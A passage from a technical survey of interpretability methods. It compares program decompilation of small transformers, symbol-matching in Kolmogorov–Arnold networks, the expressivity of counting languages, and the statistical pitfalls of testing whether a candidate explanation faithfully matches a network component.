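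| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 1,503 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.3 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check two types of brackets | 99.1 | 5,406 | 733 |

Every line is readable, but the programs are long and often rely on many small rules. In one sorting program, a head attends to a 1 if the position is early in the output and to a 4 if it is late. Attending to either digit makes that digit more likely at certain positions. The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted from an ordinary transformer has only five lines, although one contains an unmatched MLP. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their programs can be hard to follow, and suggest reading the harder ones as collections of separate features instead of one algorithm.

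The restricted models also scale badly. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the number of tokens and the maximum length to 16, the models' accuracy on the hardest task fell more than 50 percentage points behind that of standard transformers.

In a string-reversal task, the right attention patterns were harder to learn than the right pair of MLP inputs, so the limit of two inputs per MLP doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to training. A short program can reverse strings of any length. One head finds the length, an MLP subtracts the current position from it, and a second head fetches the token at the resulting position. From random starting weights, training reached only about 24 percent accuracy on strings of up to 16 tokens. When the researchers set the attention heads by hand and left the MLP's two inputs and table to be learned, accuracy rose to about 95 percent in all three runs.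 With the MLP's inputs also set by hand, it was 99.9 percent in two runs and 81 percent in the third. When they instead left the second head's choice of variables to be learned, accuracy was at most 20 percent.

On ordinary text, the restricted models did about as well as standard transformers trained on the same data. When finding names of people, places and organizations in news articles, the restricted models had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformers. F1 is a combined measure of missed and false detections. Both kinds of model were tiny by current standards, with at most three layers.

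The limit can still matter for some functions, such as the parity of three bits, which the Discrete Transformer failed to learn with two inputs per MLP. Two such MLPs could compute it in sequence, with the first computing the parity of two bits and the second combining that result with the third bit. Limiting inputs therefore shifts some of the difficulty from matching single components to understanding how many small ones work together.

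### Networks built from one-input functions

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns only functions of one input and has no MLPs in the usual sense. Each connection between two units, called an edge, has its own learned curve, and each unit adds up the outputs of the curves on its incoming edges. The curves are usually splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly.

The idea comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be written using only addition and continuous functions of one variable:

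f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( φ_q,₁(x₁) + … + φ_q,ₙ(xₙ) ), summed over q = 1, …, 2n + 1

MLP splitting produces only a sum like the one inside the brackets. Applying the outer functions Φ to such sums makes it possible to express functions that the sum alone can't. For example, squaring x₁ − x₂ gives XOR, and the product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

For four variables, the theorem needs 36 inner functions and 9 outer ones. With a library of 25 candidates, testing each function separately would take 45 × 25 = 1,125 fits, far fewer than the million candidates in the first table. This would solve the problem of several inputs only if the one-input functions were always simple enough to match, and *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees they are simple or even well behaved. The theorem guarantees that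 suitable functions exist, but they may not be recognizable.

To turn a trained KAN into a formula, researchers usually match each edge to an expression of the form

c · f(ax + b) + d

where f comes from a library and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The library that Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use has 25 functions, including powers, roots, sine, exponential and logarithm. The standard procedure samples points from the edge's curve, fits all the functions to them and keeps the one that fits best, without looking at the rest of the network.

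#### How often the edges match

A KAN can be accurate without any of its edges resembling a familiar function. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) fits one to z = sin(x + y²). The obvious solution has the curves x and y² in the first layer and a sine in the next. The trained network predicted z fairly well, but none of its curves looked like x, y² or a sine. Adding gates that can switch edges off produced curves close to x and y² in the first layer, but the sine was still spread over two layers.

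The same function has many decompositions. If one layer computes u and the next computes sin(u), the network could instead compute u³ and then the sine of its cube root. Training on prediction error doesn't favor the version that people would write.

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, measured how common the problem is. They count an edge as expressible if a short formula reproduces its curve with an error of at most 1 percent, or in a looser version 10 percent, of the curve's standard deviation. Edges with almost no effect are left out. The figures are the percentage of expressible edges in standard KANs, as medians over 30 trained networks per dataset:

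| What the network predicts | One function, 1% error | One function, 10% error | Sum of up to three, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of an aircraft wing section | 10.5 | 14.3 | 59.6 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.0 | 26.2 | 83.2 |
| Output of a power plant | 0.0 | 12.8 | 74.5 |
| Temperature at which a material becomes superconducting | 0.0 | 3.3 | 33.9 |

Almost no edge matches a single library function by the strict standard. Sums of three functions fit many more edges, but each function adds its own constants, and a formula for the whole network would contain dozens of these sums. The networks for concrete have 448 edges.

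Some researchers accept much looser fits. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) accepts a function if it explains at least 90 percent of the variance of an edge's curve, and calls this cutoff the best compromise between interpretability and reliability. A function can pass this test with an error of up to 32 percent of the curve's standard deviation, and errors on many edges can add up.

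Bagrow and Bongard propose putting the library into the network before training. Each edge is a weighted sum of library functions and a spline, and every term has a gate that training can close. A penalty on the number of open gates favors short sums. The share of edges that match one function within 1 percent rose to between 19 and 78 percent, depending on the dataset. The share of variance explained changed little, falling from 0.915 to 0.894 on the concrete dataset and rising from 0.932 to 0.937 on the power plant dataset.

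Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that part of this gain comes from how they measure it, since they test the edges with functions like those they built in. They also acknowledge that a network of readable edges can still produce an unwieldy formula.

#### Matching edges in the context of the network

Sovrano and colleagues keep the ordinary training but change how they choose the functions. They argue that several functions often fit an edge's curve almost equally well, so small differences in training determine which one is chosen. A function that fits the curve well can also work poorly once it is back in the network, because later edges amplify its errors.

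Their alternative is a greedy search:

1. Pick the most important edge that is still a spline.
2. Put one of the 25 functions in its place and train the whole network for 100 steps.
3. Record the prediction error on held-out data, then restore the network.
4. After trying all 25, keep the function with the lowest error and move on to the next edge.

For a network with 30 edges, this takes 30 × 25 × 100 = 75,000 training steps, whereas each stage of the original training took 200. Testing every combination of choices would mean 25³⁰, or about 10⁴², tests.

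The researchers compared the methods on ten physics formulas, varying the size of the network, the strength of the penalty on complexity and the amount of pruning. The greedy search had the lowest median error on seven of the ten. On the other three, matching each edge separately had the lowest median error when the network used a different type of curve instead of splines, so the choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of search. The greedy search was better than the standard procedure by a statistically significant margin on five formulas. The largest improvement was for the law that friction equals a coefficient times the force pressing two surfaces together, where the median squared error fell from 9.49 to 0.02.

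Sovrano and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute. It learns weights for all 25 functions during training, then runs the greedy search on only the best five for each edge. This version was competitive on some formulas, but on two of the ten it produced no usable network in the standard setting. They suspect that their schedule removed good functions before the weights had settled.

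These results support testing a candidate inside the network, as Huang and colleagues do. They want a program that agrees with the original model, whereas Sovrano and colleagues want a formula that fits the data. Sovrano and colleagues' method lets every other edge adjust after each replacement. This suits someone looking for a physical law, but the final formula may no longer describe the network as it was before the search.

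## What a library can express and how much of a network it covers

A search can leave a component unmatched for two reasons. The language used to write the candidates may be unable to express what the component does, which is a limit of expressiveness. Or the language can express it, but the short list of candidates doesn't include the right program, which is a limit of coverage. Coverage can be low even when the language is very expressive. D-RASP allows an MLP line to compute any function, but in the programs that Huang and colleagues print, their library replaced only 34 percent of the select operations, 30 percent of the project operations and 19 percent of the MLP operations.

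### Programs that count and compare

Huang and colleagues establish what D-RASP can express by comparing it with C-RASP, a simpler language from Yang and Chiang's *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). A C-RASP program works only with whole numbers and truth values. At each position, it can check which token is there and count the positions so far where a condition holds. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine truth values with "and" and "not". The last line's value at the last position determines whether the program accepts the string.

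Yang and Chiang give a program that checks whether brackets are properly nested. On the string "())(" it computes:

| Line | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation: more closing than opening | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched: no violations so far | yes | yes | no | no |
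| Balanced: equal numbers | no | yes | no | yes |
| Accept: matched and balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The string has two brackets of each kind, so comparing the totals isn't enough. The program rejects it because the third bracket has nothing to close.

A transformer can run such a program because a head that attends equally to all positions computes the fraction of positions where a condition holds, and an MLP can compare two fractions. The fourth line counts the results of comparing earlier counts, so it needs a second layer. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates the general rule that transformers with k layers and fixed numerical precision recognize exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs with k levels of nested counting.

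### The equivalence with D-RASP

Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. A function here assigns a predicted next token to every position in a string. The restrictions are:

- The program doesn't use the position variable, pos.
- Every entry of a select or project matrix is the logarithm of a positive fraction, or minus infinity.
- The results of aggregate and element_wise_op are rounded down to a fixed number of binary digits.

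Rounding makes it possible to translate D-RASP into C-RASP because it leaves each entry of a variable with finitely many possible values. The C-RASP program can then represent each value with a separate true-or-false statement, such as "entry 3 equals 0.25". An MLP becomes a table from input values to output values. In attention, softmax turns a score of log q into a weight proportional to q. If a head gives every a twice the weight of every b, the share of its attention on a's is 2A / (2A + B), where A and B are the numbers of a's and b's so far. This share is at least one half exactly when 2A ≥ B, which is a comparison of counts.

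In the other direction, every C-RASP comparison tests whether a weighted sum of counts, such as 2A − B, is at least zero. A D-RASP program can assign 2 to every a and −1 to every b, average these values with equal attention, and check the sign. Rounding down keeps an average of −0.001 negative, whereas rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 would turn it into zero, which would wrongly pass the test.

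The theorem doesn't guarantee that programs are readable. If an MLP takes three token frequencies as input, each with eight binary digits, its table may need 2²⁴ rows, or about 16.8 million. The theorem also applies to a language that allows arbitrary MLPs and a very wide choice of matrices, and the named primitives are a tiny part of what it allows.

It also leaves out positions, which many of the extracted programs use. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, adds two kinds of positional relation to C-RASP. A local relation refers to a position a fixed distance back, as in "the previous token is an a". A periodic relation picks out positions at regular intervals, such as every third one. The paper proves that, under an idealized training procedure, transformers generalize to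 longer inputs on every task that has a program in this extended language.

Even with these relations, C-RASP can't copy arbitrary strings. Suppose a string consists of 1,000 random bits followed by a copy of them. Apart from a few tokens near the boundary, the second half can use only a fixed number of counts from the first half. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 20 counts carry at most about 200 bits, too few to reconstruct the original 1,000. Doubling the length doubles the information needed but adds only one bit to each count. Addition is at least as hard as copying, because adding zero to a number copies it. Huang, Yang and colleagues use a different argument to show that no C-RASP program computes parity. Copying, addition and parity are also the three algorithmic tasks for which Huang and colleagues found no model that generalized and couldn't decompile any model.

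### The flip-flop language

The flip-flop language models one bit of memory. Its three symbols can stand for instructions to a light switch: a turns the light off, b turns it on, and e leaves it as it is. A string belongs to the language if the light is on at the end, so the last symbol other than e must be b.

C-RASP has no program for this, with or without local and periodic relations. The strings "abe" and "bae" have the same letter counts, although the light is on after the first and off after the second. Counting the b's that have an a before them separates these two strings, but it doesn't work in general because the light can switch any number of times and any number of e's can follow the last switch.

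Huang, Yang and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a flip-flop program existed, a few more lines could find every b where the program accepts the string up to the previous position. Such a b must follow another b with only e's in between. But an older result in logic implies that counting programs can't detect this pattern, and the researchers show that positional relations don't help.

Small differences between tasks can decide whether counting is enough. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives the example of tracking whether a bag contains a certain color. If additions and removals of the color must alternate, the color is in the bag whenever there have been more additions than removals. If the color can also be added when it is already there, with no effect, counting is not enough. Only the latest action matters, and the task becomes a flip-flop.

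The trained models agree with the theory only in part. In the 2024 experiments, transformers did not generalize to longer flip-flop strings. Huang and colleagues later tried to decompile a one-layer, one-head model that was perfectly accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols, but they could not extract a program because the model depended on the nonlinear part of layer normalization. They see this as consistent with the theory and suggest that the accuracy is high because they didn't build a hard test set. If all three symbols are equally likely, fewer than one in 400 strings of 150 symbols contains ten e's in a row, so even a model that looked back only ten positions would rarely fail.

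The theorem concerns strings of any length, though, so it doesn't imply that decompiling this model had to fail. D-RASP has a short program for strings of up to 150 symbols. One selector scores every e 10,000 lower than the other tokens, and another applies the library's rising ramp to positions. Together they put nearly all the attention on the latest symbol that isn't an e, and a small table then determines whether the string may end. The ramp is neither local nor periodic, so the proof doesn't rule it out. The model evidently solves the task in some other way.

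Of the 17 formal languages, 13 have a C-RASP program if positional relations are allowed, and Huang and colleagues decompiled models for nine of these. They decompiled none of the models for the other four, which provably have no such program. In this small sample, decompilation succeeded only when a program existed, but not always. For example, the language of brackets nested up to three deep has a program even without positional relations, but they could not decompile its model.

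### What the fitted matrix can hide

Even when the search finds a match, the primitive's name may explain very little. If the MLP's input is always a single token, the fitted matrix C, which translates the primitive's output into residual stream coordinates, can account for the entire match.

Let uⱼ be the vector with a 1 in entry j and 0 everywhere else. If x is always one of u₁, …, uₙ, then for any function f

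f(x) = f(u₁) x₁ + … + f(uₙ) xₙ = C x

where column j of C is f(uⱼ). Only one term is nonzero for each input, and it has the right value. Every function of a single token is therefore linear, and "copy" followed by C always fits. Suppose an MLP reads a digit and returns 1 if it is prime. The matching C is a single row with a 1 in the columns for 2, 3, 5 and 7. The match is called "copy", but everything about prime numbers is in C.

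Sharpen, harden and is-pure fit such an MLP just as well, because none of them changes which entry holds the 1.

The Cartesian product extends the same freedom to several inputs. If the first input is uⱼ and the second is uₖ, then

min(x⁽¹⁾[p], x⁽²⁾[q]) = 1 if p = j and q = k, and 0 otherwise.

The product is again a vector with a single 1, now with n² entries, so the first derivation applies and C can store any output for any pair. For two bits, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, C = (0, 0, 0, 1) gives AND and C = (0, 1, 1, 0) gives XOR. Both would count as a match with the Cartesian product. Such a match shows which inputs the MLP can use, but not what it computes from them. It also doesn't show that the output depends on every input, since C can give the same output for all values of one of them.

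A match with "copy" is informative for an MLP that reads token frequencies, because its inputs can be mixtures of tokens. For the input (0.5, 0.5), copy implies an output exactly halfway between the outputs for the two separate tokens. An MLP that picks the largest entry or applies a threshold would fail this test. The match is uninformative for an MLP that reads only the current token, since its inputs are never mixtures.

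C becomes part of the next matrix in the program, so the hidden function is preserved there. A reader can find it for ten digits, but not among the 16.8 million numbers needed to compare two products of three tokens. A fair measure of coverage would therefore count an MLP as explained only if the matrices that use its output are also readable.

### The choice of vocabulary

Coverage also depends on the terms the candidates use to describe a component. A library that includes "attends to the token after an earlier copy" can describe an induction head with a single candidate, while a library of parts of speech can describe little of what the head does.

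Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had to choose such a vocabulary for each of three models. Their Manifestation Unit Protocol gives every component a standard record, so that a user can ask, for example, which filters respond to dogs. One field lists how strongly the component is associated with each concept in a fixed vocabulary:

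| Model | Components | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Generator of face images | 512 dimensions of its internal code | 40 facial attributes |
| Small image classifier | 224 filters | The 10 classes it predicts |
| GPT-2 Small | 144 attention heads | Measures of attention routing, such as induction, copying and attention to the previous token |

Each component's main label is the concept most strongly associated with it. Every component therefore gets a label, which makes coverage look complete even when the library lacks the right concept. For example, the classifier's ten classes don't include "wheel", so a filter that responded to wheels could be recorded only as a filter for cars or trucks.

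Chouman and colleagues tested whether a search of the GPT-2 records finds heads whose roles were already known. Some of these heads copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. A search that returned 30 heads found five of the seven such heads in layers 7 to 9, whereas 30 random heads would include about 1.5 of them on average. The routing vocabulary works for these heads, but it comes from earlier interpretability research, which also identified the heads in the test, so the result can't show how well the vocabulary describes kinds of heads that nobody has studied.

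A reasonable general rule for choosing primitives can exclude the one a particular model needs. Huang and colleagues excluded shifted diagonals from the list for project matrices, reasoning that vocabulary tokens have no natural order. But the numbers in their counting task are ordered, so the search found no match for the matrix that adds 1. In one model that copies strings in reverse, several learned matrices resemble primitives, but the search replaced only one of them. The researchers suspect that the model treats special markers in ways that no primitive captures.

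### Adding primitives after the search

Adding primitives for unmatched components, as Huang and colleagues suggest, raises coverage by construction. With one new primitive per unmatched component, any library could reach 100 percent, and that figure would not show whether networks are built from a small set of simple functions. The same problem arises if researchers choose a vocabulary because it recovers certain known heads and then report how many of those heads it recovers.

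Refusing to change the library would be worse, because the first list reflects only what researchers expected to find. Unmatched components are also the best source of ideas for new primitives. In the programs of Huang and colleagues, unmatched MLPs in the models for sorting, counting and copying in reverse all sharpen a mixture of tokens and help produce the end marker when there is nothing left to output. A researcher could write a primitive for this behavior after studying only the sorting model. If it then matched the MLPs in the other two models without further changes, that would be evidence of a shared function.

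Models trained with different random seeds could serve the same purpose, and Huang and colleagues already have ten such models for each of eight tasks. A primitive developed on one sorting model should at least match components in the other nine. Reporting coverage before and after each addition would show readers how much of it came from the original list.

### Larger libraries

A larger library covers more components, but its entries are harder to survey, its explanations tend to be longer, and more of its matches are accidental. The three kinds of library make this trade in different ways:

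| | Hand-written primitives | Programs from a language model | Formulas built from operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14 for an MLP with one input | 1,664 | 5.2 million with up to ten nodes |
| Numbers fitted for each match | Tens of thousands, in C | None | One per constant |
| What the reader gets | A familiar operation and a matrix | A Python function | A formula, readable if its inputs are |
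| Common problem | Nothing fits | The program misses rare exceptions | The formula fits the data but not the computation |

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how much freedom a search has. Picking one of 14 primitives takes less than 4 bits, and picking one of 5.2 million formulas takes about 22. But in the sorting model, whose residual stream has 256 coordinates and whose vocabulary has 154 tokens, C for a primitive such as harden contains 39,424 fitted numbers. The search with the fewest candidates therefore has by far the most flexible fit. The programs of Hayes and colleagues have to reproduce the attention matrix with no fitted matrix in between, so a good score is stronger evidence for the program itself.

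Hand-written primitives are still the easiest to understand when the inputs are mixtures and the remaining matrices are simple. Using a small library first, and a larger one only for what the small one doesn't explain, would keep most explanations short, provided the larger library has to meet a stricter standard.

More description can also make a library harder to search. Chouman and colleagues got the best results for GPT-2 using only two fields of each record, the concepts and the relationships to other components. Adding the fields for the component's identity and detailed statistics made the search worse.

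### Whole language models

The programs of Hayes and colleagues come closest to covering every head in a language model, since each head has a best program in the pool. How well that program fits varies with depth, and in GPT-2, heads in later layers are generally easier to fit than those in earlier ones.

The heads that are easiest to cover may also matter least. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best-fitted heads, and compared the results with setting the heads' outputs to zero. In TinyLlama, both raised perplexity by about the same amount until roughly a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. The researchers conclude that many of these heads are attention sinks that the model can nearly do without. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than zeroing did at every level tested. The percentage of heads matched doesn't show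 this difference, so coverage figures would be more informative if they weighted each head by how much removing it harms the model.

These programs also leave the values and all the MLPs unexplained. Decompilation to D-RASP would include them, but Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. They think it more plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as a likely example, but they have not tested this.

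The method would need considerable changes first. It handles models that add a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most current language models encode positions differently. Its matrices also grow with the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a token-to-token matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, and a Cartesian product of three tokens would have 125 trillion.

Some of the information in a language model can't be described by a short program. For example, no formula turns the names of countries into those of their capitals, so the shortest accurate description is a table with a row for each country. If an MLP stored these facts and read only the current token, a search would report "copy" and put the whole table into C. The table would then be the explanation, and its usefulness would depend on whether a person could read it.

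## Testing whether a match is faithful

Coverage is a count of matches, and a match means only that a candidate passed the test its researchers chose. The common tests, from the least to the most demanding, are:

| Test | What researchers compare | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | The candidate's output and the component's | Later layers may depend on the small part that differs |
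| Same top prediction | The model's most likely token before and after substitution | The other probabilities may have changed a lot |
| Similar distribution | All of the model's output probabilities before and after substitution | The candidate may read the wrong inputs |
| Interchange intervention | How the model and the explanation respond to an internal value from another input | A flexible translation between the two can force agreement |

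The order is only rough. If a component hardly matters, a candidate can fail the first test badly and still pass the next two.

Suppose a component returns either (10, 0.1) or (10, −0.1), and the next layer uses only the second number. A candidate that always returns (10, 0) matches the output closely, with a squared error of 0.01 against a squared length of about 100, but it loses all the information the next layer uses. Substituting the candidate for the component in the network would reveal the problem.

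Comparing only the top prediction is also lenient. If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the modified model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the top prediction is the same. But a model that samples its answers would now say "no" four times as often. The Kullback–Leibler divergence registers the change:

0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.23

Researchers usually average the divergence over many inputs, which can hide rare failures. One input in a thousand with a divergence of 5 adds only 0.005 to the average.

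### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on the source and record one internal value. Then they run it on the base and overwrite that value with the recorded one. They make the same swap in the program that is supposed to explain the network, and compare the program's output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the outputs agree.

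This test can expose a candidate that passes all the others. For example, a model might decide whether a string has more a's than b's. Its attention heads compute the share of each letter, and an MLP returns 1 if the share of a's is above one half. The candidate returns 1 if the share of b's is below one half. The shares always add up to 1, so the candidate's output is correct for every string.

If the base is "aab" and the source is "abb", replacing only the base's share of b's with the source's makes the shares of a's and b's both 2/3. The MLP still returns 1 because it ignores the b's, but the candidate returns 0.

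No real string has two shares of 2/3, so the candidate predicts the model's behavior on strings as well as any other. But it would mislead someone who wanted to edit the model, for example by removing the head that computes the share of b's.

Huang and colleagues call a program causally faithful if its match accuracy, the second test in the table, is at least 90 percent. Swaps would add little before pruning, when the program is an exact translation of the network. Pruning and newly trained MLPs can break this correspondence, and match accuracy on ordinary inputs may not detect this.

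### Choosing the best of many candidates

A bad candidate can pass any of these tests by luck, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a candidate's true match accuracy is 88 percent and the bar is 90. On 100 random inputs, the average number of matches is 88, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or 3.2. The candidate will therefore reach 90 about one time in three. The last column assumes 14 such candidates with independent results:

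| Test inputs | One candidate passes | At least one of 14 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 32% |
| 10,000 | less than 1 in a billion | less than 1 in 100 million |

Results for candidates tested on the same inputs aren't independent, because an easy sample helps all of them. The true figures are probably lower than those in the last column, but never lower than those for a single candidate.

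The winner's score also overstates its accuracy. On 100 inputs, the best of the 14 would score about 93 percent on average, although its true accuracy is 88 percent. Testing the winner again on inputs that were not used to choose it removes this bias. The new sample has to be large, since the winner would still pass one time in three on 100 fresh inputs. Anyone who picks another candidate after seeing the result needs new data again.

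Fresh inputs are easy to generate for algorithmic tasks, since a short script is enough. They matter most when the selection rule favors candidates that barely pass the threshold. Huang and colleagues' rule does this because it selects the shortest program that reaches 90 percent, and shorter programs tend to match less well.

Large gains are less likely to be due to luck. When Hayes and colleagues chose the best program for each TinyLlama head from the whole pool, the average IoU rose by 0.39. If all 704 programs were equally good, a gain that large would require a typical measurement error of about 0.12 per program, which is implausible unless the researchers scored the programs on very few sentences.

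Fresh data can't help if the component hardly matters, because then almost any candidate passes. Two controls address this. One is to delete the component and see how much of the damage the candidate avoids:

share recovered = (candidate's score − score after deletion) / (original score − score after deletion)

If a model scores 100 percent with the original component, 93 percent with it deleted and 95 percent with the candidate in its place, the candidate passes a 90 percent bar but recovers only 2/7 of the loss. The fairest form of deletion is Li and Janson's, which replaces the component with the constant that harms performance least. The other control is to insert candidates that should be wrong, as Hayes and colleagues did with programs from another category. If these score as well as the chosen candidate, its score is not evidence that it matches the component.

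### Many perfect explanations of one network

Several incompatible explanations can pass even when none of them passes by chance. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens in networks small enough to try nearly every explanation. The networks are MLPs with two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each, and one output per task, where each task is a logic gate such as AND or XOR. The researchers trained the networks on zeros and ones with a little random noise added, until the squared error was below 0.001 per gate.

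They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran each possible subnetwork on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no mistakes. For each of these circuits, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates. A neuron can be read as a gate if some threshold separates the activations where the gate should be 1 from those where it should be 0.
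- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down formulas for the task, such as "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)" for XOR. Then they tried assigning each intermediate step to every possible group of neurons, and kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent.

For a network with three neurons per hidden layer that computes XOR, the first search found 85 perfect circuits. These had 45,543 readings in total, an average of 536 each. In the second search, the researchers tried only two formulas. Both passed, with a total of 159 perfect assignments.

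A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have several readings. In one of its circuits, a neuron in the first hidden layer has a low activation when both inputs are 1, a medium one when exactly one of them is, and a high one when neither is. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is set at −0.003 and "neither" if it is set at 0.321. Both readings fit the data, and the later neurons can be interpreted to match either. In total, the circuit has 24 readings.

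The whole network has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. The algorithm-first search covered 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed, with 12 assignments among them. The two searches allow different kinds of explanation, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but interchange interventions seem to rule out many explanations that pass a check of ordinary activations.

Even the four formulas are less different than they look. Two of them are

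- NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)
- NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

and these are the same formula with 0 and 1 exchanged at the intermediate steps. Their assignments use the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair, which differs from the first only by checking "A OR B" a second time. In this network, then, the number of passing formulas exaggerates the disagreement about the algorithm. The disagreement about location is real, because either of two neurons can stand for "A OR B".

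#### Does the problem shrink in larger networks?

As network size increased from k = 2 to k = 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Méloux and colleagues skipped the largest circuits to save time, so the circuit-first figures are lower bounds. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

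Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs almost halved the average number of circuits, from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

A two-input gate has only four possible inputs on which to test an explanation, so richer tasks might leave fewer explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues tried a somewhat richer task, using a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, but its last few layers, which have three neurons each, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Nobody has run an exhaustive search of this kind on a transformer language model, and it would not be feasible.

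Matching single components allows fewer rival explanations. In a D-RASP program, the network's wiring determines which variables an MLP reads, and the list of candidates is short. Candidates still tie in some cases, such as when the input is always a single token. Reporting every candidate that passes, instead of only the selected one, would reveal these ties.

### When the translation does the work

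Before swapping values, researchers must decide where the network represents each program variable. In large networks, a variable is usually spread across many neurons, so they train a map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. Most studies allow only linear maps.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes perfectly on every network that solves the task. The proof also assumes a few other things, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to any output.

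The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

With a neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The largest model began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start. Linear maps came close to that only once the model was fully trained.

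These scores come from held-out sentences, so memorization of the training sentences doesn't explain them. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that the map had not seen in training. A map that had located a general variable should have worked for new names, so this map had learned something about particular names.

Huang and colleagues fit a linear map between each primitive and the MLP's output, which leaves some freedom in how a primitive can be matched. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much. If the library matched just as many components there, the matches in the trained network would not be evidence that training had produced those functions.

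### Is one right explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to their results, including accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. They point to a dispute over a method for finding variables in language models. Critics objected that the method's interventions could work through normally dormant pathways, and defenders answered that the explanations still allowed prediction and control. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, although the two describe the world in different terms.

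Accepting any candidate that passes the substitution test is reasonable when the aim is to replace a component with one that needs less compute. It is less convincing for predicting failures, because two explanations can agree on every input tested so far and still make different predictions about an unusual one. Unusual inputs are often the reason for wanting an explanation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper that discusses the results of Sutter and colleagues, takes a similar view. For one precisely defined behavior of one network, agreement under interventions seems to be all anyone could demand. But a good explanation of more interesting behavior should also apply to other versions of the task. For example, if an explanation correctly describes how a system judges whether two pairs are alike in the same way, the same algorithm should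 still work when the task uses shapes and arrows.

Another response is to require several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, and that researchers should show that anything they leave out has no effect. Their own circuit search only required a subnetwork to give the right answers after the rest of the network had been removed. They did not run a stricter search, which would presumably keep fewer circuits.

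The last option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Huang and colleagues do this by testing "copy" first and keeping the shortest program that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations. They ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. Preferring short programs makes results easier to read and compare, but training doesn't necessarily favor short programs, so brevity alone is weak evidence that a network computes its output the way the program does.

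### Networks with a known program

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinarily trained network in advance. Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can test a method on networks whose program is known. The compiled networks also provide training data for a different approach, in which a neural network learns to recover the program directly from the weights.

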